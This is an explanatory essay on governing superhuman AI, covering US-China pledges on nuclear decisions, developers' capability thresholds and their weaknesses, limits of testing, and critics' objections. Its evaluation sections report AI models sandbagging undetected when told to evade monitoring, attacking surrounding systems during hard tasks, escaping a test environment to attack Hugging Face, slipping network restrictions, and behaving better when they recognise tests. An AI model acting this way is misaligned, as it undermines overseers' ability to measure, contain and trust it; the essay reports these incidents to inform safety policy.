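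The 2024 statement covers only the final decision. A president could make that decision personally after software had detected the supposed attack, estimated its size and drafted possible responses. If the warning was false, the president could keep the pledge and still start a war by mistake. The American wording is better because "informing" seems to cover early warning and advice, though a person in the loop may still accept whatever the software reports. Neither text restricts using AI to track another country's submarines.

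The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals to fill some of these gaps. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they don't use the term for different degrees of automation. He also wants to ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems.

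The two governments have begun to talk about AI more broadly. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

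Presidents Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is broader than the 2024 pledge but less formal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how it would work.

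The incident channel could be more useful than a general promise, because a government whose software had attacked a foreign network by mistake could use it to say so quickly. It isn't ready yet. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Even once the channel works, a government that receives such a message during a crisis might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

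## Safety rules triggered by capability tests

No treaty limits what AI developers may build, so the most detailed rules about dangerous abilities are ones the developers wrote for themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such rules in 2025, and that most measures of this kind remain voluntary. The companies promise to add safeguards to a model, delay its release or stop developing it if it turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

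OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the usual steps:

1. The company identifies abilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. For each ability, it sets capability thresholds, levels at which it requires extra safeguards.
3. It runs automated tests on each new model. If the results are unclear, it can add slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.
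4. An internal group of senior staff decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
5. If it has, the same group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds similar features in other companies' rules, including conditions for halting development and a promise to test models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities.

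### Which thresholds depend on human experts

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capabilities "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capabilities "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

Anthropic uses separate levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains both. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.)

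| Area | Level | What the model can do | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry (OpenAI) | High | Help novices create known threats | Novices with the tools of 2021 |
| | Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without people | Experts, or none |
| Cybersecurity (OpenAI) | High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | None |
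| | Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack | None |
| AI research (OpenAI) | High | Help as much as a good assistant for every researcher | Mid-career research engineers |
| | Critical | Work as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Research scientists, or the 2024 pace |
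| Biology and chemistry (Anthropic) | CB-1 | Meaningfully help to make a known weapon | People with basic technical training |
| | CB-2 | Replace the scarce talent needed for new weapons | Rare experts |

The cybersecurity thresholds are defined by the target of an attack rather than by comparison with a group of people. An attack on a well-defended browser either works or fails, so a tester can apply these thresholds even to a model that outperforms every human. CB-2 is harder to apply because someone has to judge whether the model's work is as good as that of a very small number of specialists. OpenAI also does not specify which research scientists a "superhuman" agent must surpass, or by how much. Its alternative measure is the pace of progress, but this cannot confirm that the threshold has been crossed until AI has sped up research for several months.

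The definition of severe harm leaves out some of the abilities in which AI has most clearly overtaken people. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition, so a model would not trigger any threshold by out-arguing champion debaters. OpenAI now handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

### Where the tests stop working

The simplest problem is that tests run out of hard tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

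$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When *t* = *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose *β* is 1 and the longest tasks take a person 16 hours. A model with a 32-hour horizon would complete two-thirds of them, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would complete four-fifths. On ten such tasks, the second model would complete about one more than the first, a difference that could easily be luck. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

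Longer tasks would help, but measuring how long they take people is expensive. Twenty tasks of 160 hours each, with three experts attempting every task, would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. If horizons doubled every four months, tasks four times as long would keep the test useful for only another eight months.

Graders are another weak point. To test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams of experts use it on difficult research scenarios and asked graders to score their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The low scores probably reflect real faults, because the model often overestimated how new its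 ideas were. But they could also partly reflect the problem Manheim described, that experts may not recognise work better than their own.

A model might also fail a test because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time, and an attacker might later get better results from it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. To get closer to the true level, it tests versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests.

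Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without being caught when testers instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors might therefore have missed sandbagging in Astra's real tests, though this result doesn't show that any occurred. The company found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and other tests suggested that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

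Collecting the best evidence can take longer than the time between model releases. The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. A company would have to either slow its releases considerably to run a similar trial of each model or rely on quicker tests and results from older models.

### What a clean record proves

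The rule that limits what driverless cars' records can prove about deaths also applies to tests of models. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

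| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 300 test runs without a failure, a tester still can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. Millions of people use the leading models, so a failure too rare to appear in testing could happen many times a day.

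The rule also applies to dangerous abilities. A model that fails at an attack 300 times in a row might still succeed 1% of the time. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying, and at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Testers should therefore give a model at least as many attempts as a determined attacker could make.

These limits are valid only if the trials resemble real use. If a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, even 3 million clean runs may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

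### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

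OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company's largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, so the test could no longer measure improvement. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

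OpenAI released Astra two days later with restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features, an approach similar to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. When tested with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, the general version refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters should stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

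OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but by the 3/*n* rule, a model that made no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate of 3%.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused some of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls, then announced at the same time that the model was Critical and that it judged the safeguards sufficient. This may comply with the framework, since the model was only suspected of being Critical before September. But OpenAI decided when the rule applied, what the standard required and whether Astra met it, all within 25 days.

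OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, and most of the text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September designation used the 2025 definition.

### When testing itself is dangerous

Companies have to test a dangerous ability before they know how strong it is. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which suggests that the environment had been built for weaker systems. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", based on incidents during cyber evaluations, including its own, rather than on test scores.

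OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosures. The company has also built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

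As in automated trading, most of the delay comes before anyone gives the order to stop, so a faster off switch does little to shorten it. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert could take 30 minutes after monitors picked up suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't.

### Promises that have changed

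Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not meet the required standard. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that unconditional promise and presents thresholds and safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

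One reasonable argument for this change is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, a competitor will build the dangerous model anyway, and the careful company will have less influence over how others use it. But the condition removes the promise to pause in a close race, where it matters most. Nobody has a significant lead in such a race, so if every company adopted the same rule, none would have to pause.

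Since 2025, a related clause in OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

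The people who apply the rules may have changed too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still exists and that the leaders for each area of risk report to the head of safety. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for biology and cybersecurity, but the accounts differ on whether a single team still looks at the risks as a whole. This matters for a model whose abilities in one area could help it get around safeguards in another.

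### Outside evaluators and the November system cards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer and can examine models before release. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. By November, OpenAI had announced an arrangement that Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls only "somewhat embedded".

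Anthropic's latest system card shows why outside estimates are useful. One of the company's measures for automated AI research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its risk threshold. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not be confident in its decision given that estimate.

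The estimate concerned a newer internal model, though one with fairly similar abilities, so it isn't a direct contradiction. But a plausible range that extends well above 2 can't show that the pace has stayed below 2. With this uncertainty, Anthropic should add safeguards if it has to show that the model is below the threshold, but it can carry on if someone else has to show that the model is above it.

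Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that the company doesn't explain what score would have changed the decision. Without a score fixed in advance, a company can accept a series of increases that each look too small to matter. But developers might train models in ways that keep them just below a fixed score, or a flawed test might put a model above it by mistake. Publishing the score, along with the reasons for any departure from it, would at least let outsiders see when a company had changed its standard.

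### What the law adds

A company can rewrite a voluntary rule whenever it becomes inconvenient. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes this somewhat harder by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, that is up to €1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about when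 to release a model.

Legal rules can also cover risks that a company has chosen to leave out of its own safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, includes harmful manipulation.

Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers, which deals more directly with the problem of companies assessing themselves. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. But audits work best alongside specific rules, because if a company's framework doesn't specify what score would trigger a threshold, the auditor can't establish that the company should have acted sooner.

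### Whether thresholds are still worth having

The best argument for thresholds is that they give developers more time even when the tests are imprecise. OpenAI acted on suspicion alone when it paused training, improved Astra's resistance to misuse and limited access to its strongest features. In 2025, developers also added safeguards in biology without proof that their models could help novices. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If a rule is written in advance, employees can cite it when a release date is close.

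A delay of a few weeks helps only if somebody uses it. That may be enough time to train better filters or warn the maintainers of important software, but not to replace old hospital computers or train more biosecurity staff. Thresholds also don't slow a competitor with weaker rules.

Critics argue that companies should not judge their own models, because the people deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold work for a business that profits from its release. The Astra case is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since OpenAI gave its own model the most serious rating and accepted the resulting delays, although such a rating also advertises how capable the model is. The criticism is more convincing when the evidence is ambiguous, as with Anthropic's pace of research, because a company can then choose the interpretation that suits it without hiding anything.

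Developers have the best access to their models and often know them best, so excluding them would make the tests worse. A better arrangement would let them run the tests but give the final decision on a threshold to someone with no stake in the release. In their list of research priorities, Bengio and colleagues call for secure access for independent evaluators and for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested. Outside evaluators would face the same shortage of hard tasks and qualified graders as the companies do. They would also need a legal right to examine models before release, because a company that invites them voluntarily can stop after an unwelcome result.

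## Objections to treating superhuman performance as a danger

A developer that holds back a model because of a test score assumes that outperforming people at a task can be dangerous in itself. Some critics reply that machines have always outperformed people and that society has coped. Others argue that narrow systems are the safe kind of AI. Critics also doubt that test scores reflect real work, and worry that people will die while a better system waits for approval.

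### AI as a normal technology

Machines can outperform people at a task without taking control of anything, as cranes do at lifting and calculators do at arithmetic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will be similar. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and expect its effects to take decades.

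Some critics distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. On this view, a highly capable AI system is a threat only if it also gains power, and people can prevent that without making it less capable. They can limit its access, audit it, or fit automatic stops like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges.

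Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' futures, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

Finally, they think AI should be compared with people who use AI. They see few important tasks like chess, where machines easily beat people because the game rewards fast calculation. When a task does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the parts that need it and people keep control of the whole system.

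This last argument is only partly right. A person with a tool can do worse than the tool alone, as people usually did in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled when the AI was better than they were. Speed also poorly explains the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, since biologists had worked on that problem for about 50 years.

### How quickly people adopt AI

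The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which expects AI to advance very fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most careful ones. A hospital that wanted a prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff. A doctor can now open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

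These figures count users without measuring how much they rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hours are a sensible measure of economic effects but a poor measure of risk, because an official can get a bad policy from a chatbot in one short session.

The economic half of the argument has held up fairly well. The commentator Richard Hanania accepts in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid technical progress were right, and asks where the growth and job losses are. The journalist Derek Thompson also accepts that AI's economic effects have been slow so far but is much more worried about its risks, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. They answered him in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

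In that reply, they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They rely instead on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Like Carlini and colleagues, they cite fuzzers, which they say have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years but ended up helping defenders. They admit the change was painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

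That precedent applies only if defenders can keep up with repairs, and in 2026 maintainers were failing to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan want much more money spent on defending schools, hospitals and power grids, and say governments have done little so far. Their original essay explicitly leaves out military AI, where adoption has been fast even though mistakes kill people.

### Two predictions about human limits

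Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could test their view of human ability. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for teams, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

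Their reason is that some error is unavoidable, and that trained people are already close to the limit. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

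Part of the expected Brier score comes from the randomness of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce that part. Suppose the true probability is 70%. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average and one who said 60% would score 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01. We would need about 660 independent questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of telling the two forecasters apart.

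AI forecasting systems have nevertheless caught up quickly. Most consist of a general-purpose model and software that guides it through lengthy research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that read 16 websites in its first two minutes and took five minutes to produce a forecast. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

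In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity means no statistically detectable difference between the two. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants.

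| Evidence | Humans in the comparison | Result | Relevance to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Superforecasters, the best in the field | No detectable difference | Strong, but a tie is not a win |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Whoever entered | AI first, second and fifth | Moderate: mixed topics, and perhaps not the best people |
| Trading on Kalshi, a prediction market | Other traders | One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months | Weak: one exceptional winner, and opponents with unknown training |

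The cup's questions included the price of oil and the spread of a virus as well as political events. Telling the Future, whose author has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A seasonal cup also probably has too few questions to separate skill from luck among the top entrants.

No published result shows AI clearly beating a team of trained people with simple tools on geopolitical questions, so the forecasting prediction has not yet failed on its exact terms. But it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025. Results from live tournaments are also easier to trust than earlier results from tests on past events, because a model may have learned the outcomes of those events in training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to act as if it hadn't doesn't reliably work.

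People may keep an advantage over AI systems on harder forecasting questions. The forecasting cup covered only about four months, and nobody has rigorously tested AI forecasts over several years. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, are more useful to governments than simple ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts think they still trail the best human forecasters.

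Even if AI only ever matches human forecasters, it could change who has access to good forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to Hindustan Times. Small charities could afford the AI forecasts, but hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, expects AI to dominate prediction markets so thoroughly that ordinary investors can no longer profit there, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. He sells an AI forecasting system, so he has a reason to talk up its strength.

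The prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests is harder to test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outdid champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations, but changing an opinion didn't require participants to give anything up. The donations came from a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with £20 because people often give to charity willingly. These results therefore don't refute the prediction, but they do show that it covers only part of the danger, since a campaign can swing an election without persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

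Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have published a verdict on either prediction. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a sharp break, for example because AI begins to improve itself. He and Kapoor had already written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the core of their thesis was how technology affects society, not any specific effect. A failed prediction about forecasting would not refute that core, but it would weaken their argument that AI is easy to control, which depends partly on AI never being much more capable than people who use it.

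### Narrow systems as the safe alternative

Some people who are very worried about AI see superhuman ability at a single task as part of the solution. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence with generality and autonomy. He wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of the three. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. The Singapore Consensus draws on the same idea.

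To escape human control, a system would have to pursue some aim, recognise that people might stop it, and have skills outside its task, such as deceiving staff or copying itself to other computers. A chess program has none of these, however well it plays. It can't plan to avoid being switched off, because it deals only with positions on a board. If a narrow system can cure a disease, society gets the benefit without the risk of losing control of it.

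This is a good argument about escape, but many harms can happen without it. Knight Capital's router lost $460 million while doing a version of its ordinary job. The Patriot system that shot down a British aircraft was under its crew's control. A person could use a narrow protein design tool to disguise a dangerous sequence. A hospital can come to depend on a narrow system so heavily that its doctors can no longer work without it.

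Aguirre's argument also doesn't apply to the systems most people now use. General-purpose models combine several strengths, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has emphasised. Suppose a serious fraud requires skill in identifying people, writing persuasively and breaking into computers, and 1 adult in 1,000 has each skill. If the skills were independent, only 1 adult in a billion would have all three. Criminals have therefore had to recruit accomplices, who cost money and may talk to the police. A model with all three skills removes the need for accomplices, even if it is no better than a specialist at any of them.

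Such models can also become autonomous after release, since anyone with access can add software that lets them take actions and run for hours. So developers can reduce the risk of losing control by building narrow tools, but they will still need safeguards against misuse, speed and dependence. Narrow tools make some of these safeguards easier because testers have fewer kinds of input to check.

### What a test score measures

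A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam rewards remembered knowledge, which is a language model's strength. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and there is no single correct answer to mark it against. They argue that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

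Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists shows the same problem. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said he had based his view of the profession on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He also overlooked that hospitals would order more scans when AI made each one cheaper to read.

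Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease achieved a superhuman score that did not at first carry over to clinics. On stored images from Thailand's screening programme, it caught 97% of the patients who needed a referral, while the staff who normally graded the images caught 74%. When nurses in 11 Thai clinics began to use it, it rejected about 21% of the images as too unclear to grade, often because the rooms were badly lit. If those images were as likely as the rest to show disease, the system itself would have caught only about 77% of cases (0.97 × 0.79), hardly more than the staff. Later results in Thai clinics were much better.

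Sometimes the test is faulty. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the checks could count sepsis that a doctor had already spotted as a correct prediction.

Companies' demonstrations need similar care. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues noticed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released it or the code. They also pointed out that building a simple operating system is a common student exercise, so the agents might have copied an existing one.

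The objection is strong against claims that AI can replace a profession, and it also fits the biology trial in which models that outscored virologists gave novices little help. It is weaker for software attacks, because a test in which a model takes over a real browser is nearly the same as the harmful act. Harm also requires less reliability than useful work, since an attacker can keep trying.

Inflated scores can also be dangerous because people may trust a system that performs worse than they do, as critics of military targeting software argue.

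### The cost of holding a system back

If a system really is better than people, every month of delay harms someone. Suppose a new sepsis tool would save *b* lives a month, and a trial would delay it by *t* months. There is a probability *q* that the tool has a hidden flaw that would kill *H* people before anyone noticed, and the trial would find such a flaw with probability *d*. The trial saves more lives than it costs if

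$$q\,d\,H > b\,t$$

Take a tool that would save 50 lives a month, with a 10% chance of a flaw that would kill 2,000 people.

| Trial | Chance of finding a flaw | Lives lost by waiting | Lives saved on average by finding a flaw | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two months | 60% | 100 | 120 | 20 saved |
| Six months | 80% | 300 | 160 | 140 lost |

The short trial is worthwhile, but the long one does more harm than releasing the tool untested. If the chance of a flaw were 20%, the long trial would save 20 lives and the short one 140. The numbers are invented, and in practice *q* and *H* are the hardest to estimate. The hospitals could also start by using the tool in a few wards, where patients would benefit at once and a flaw would harm fewer people.

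Regulators tend to give too little weight to the harm caused by delaying useful AI tools. When a faulty tool kills a patient, the family can sue, but nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed tool would have saved. Delaying driverless cars may do the most harm of this kind, if their safety record on city streets holds up elsewhere.

Delay can also weaken security. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later governments undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about AI. They think restrictions gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They add that hospitals and small firms outside the approved group lose a tool they could have used to defend themselves.

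A delay of a few months can still be valuable. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found thousands of serious flaws in that time. Whether the restriction was worth it depends on how many of those flaws they repaired before attackers had a comparable model, and on how much harm came to organisations without access. Nobody seems to have measured that harm. Caution is also especially useful before an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, because a company can still release a withheld model later.

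### How chess adapted

Machines have outperformed humans at chess for longer than at almost any other activity, and people still play, watch and earn a living from the game. Organisers achieved this by keeping machines out of human games, not by having people supervise the machines.

Chess organisers first responded to strong computers by changing the rules. Long games used to stop overnight and resume the next day, but organisers abandoned the practice once players could use a computer to find the best continuation. The international chess federation, FIDE, later banned phones from the playing area, and major tournaments scan players for electronic devices. Some also delay their broadcasts, often by 15 minutes, so that an accomplice can't follow the game live.

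Chess organisers had good reason to worry about accomplices. At the 2010 Olympiad, a man in France checked the positions of the French player Sébastien Feller with a chess program and sent the moves to the team's captain by text message. The captain then passed them on to Feller by standing behind particular tables. In 2019, the grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught using a phone in a toilet during a tournament.

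Officials also use chess programs to detect cheating, by comparing a player's moves with the program's choices. Suppose a player of a certain strength should match the program on half of 200 moves, and actually matches it on 130. If the moves were independent, the excess in standard deviations would be

$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 4.2$$

An honest player would do this well only about once in 90,000 such samples. That is strong evidence, but officials who screened 100,000 samples a year would expect to flag about one innocent player.

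The method is much weaker against occasional cheating. Five hints over the same 200 moves would add only two or three matches, because the player would have found some of the moves anyway, and *z* would rise by about 0.35. In 2022, Magnus Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, whom he later accused of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger, but FIDE's investigators found no statistical evidence that he had cheated in in-person games.

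Chess had several advantages that hospitals and armies lack. Spectators want to watch people compete even though machines play better, whereas patients want a correct diagnosis whoever makes it. A tournament takes place in one room, under rules that every player accepts. Every move is recorded, and anyone can check the game with a free program that is stronger than the players. A player can lose a game or a prize because of an arbiter's mistake, but no lives are at risk.

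Where one of these advantages is missing, chess has adapted less well. Online organisers can't search a player's home, so they rely on statistics, cameras and shared screens. In correspondence chess, where players have days per move, the main federation allows computer help because it could hardly prevent it. Almost every top-level correspondence game now ends in a draw.
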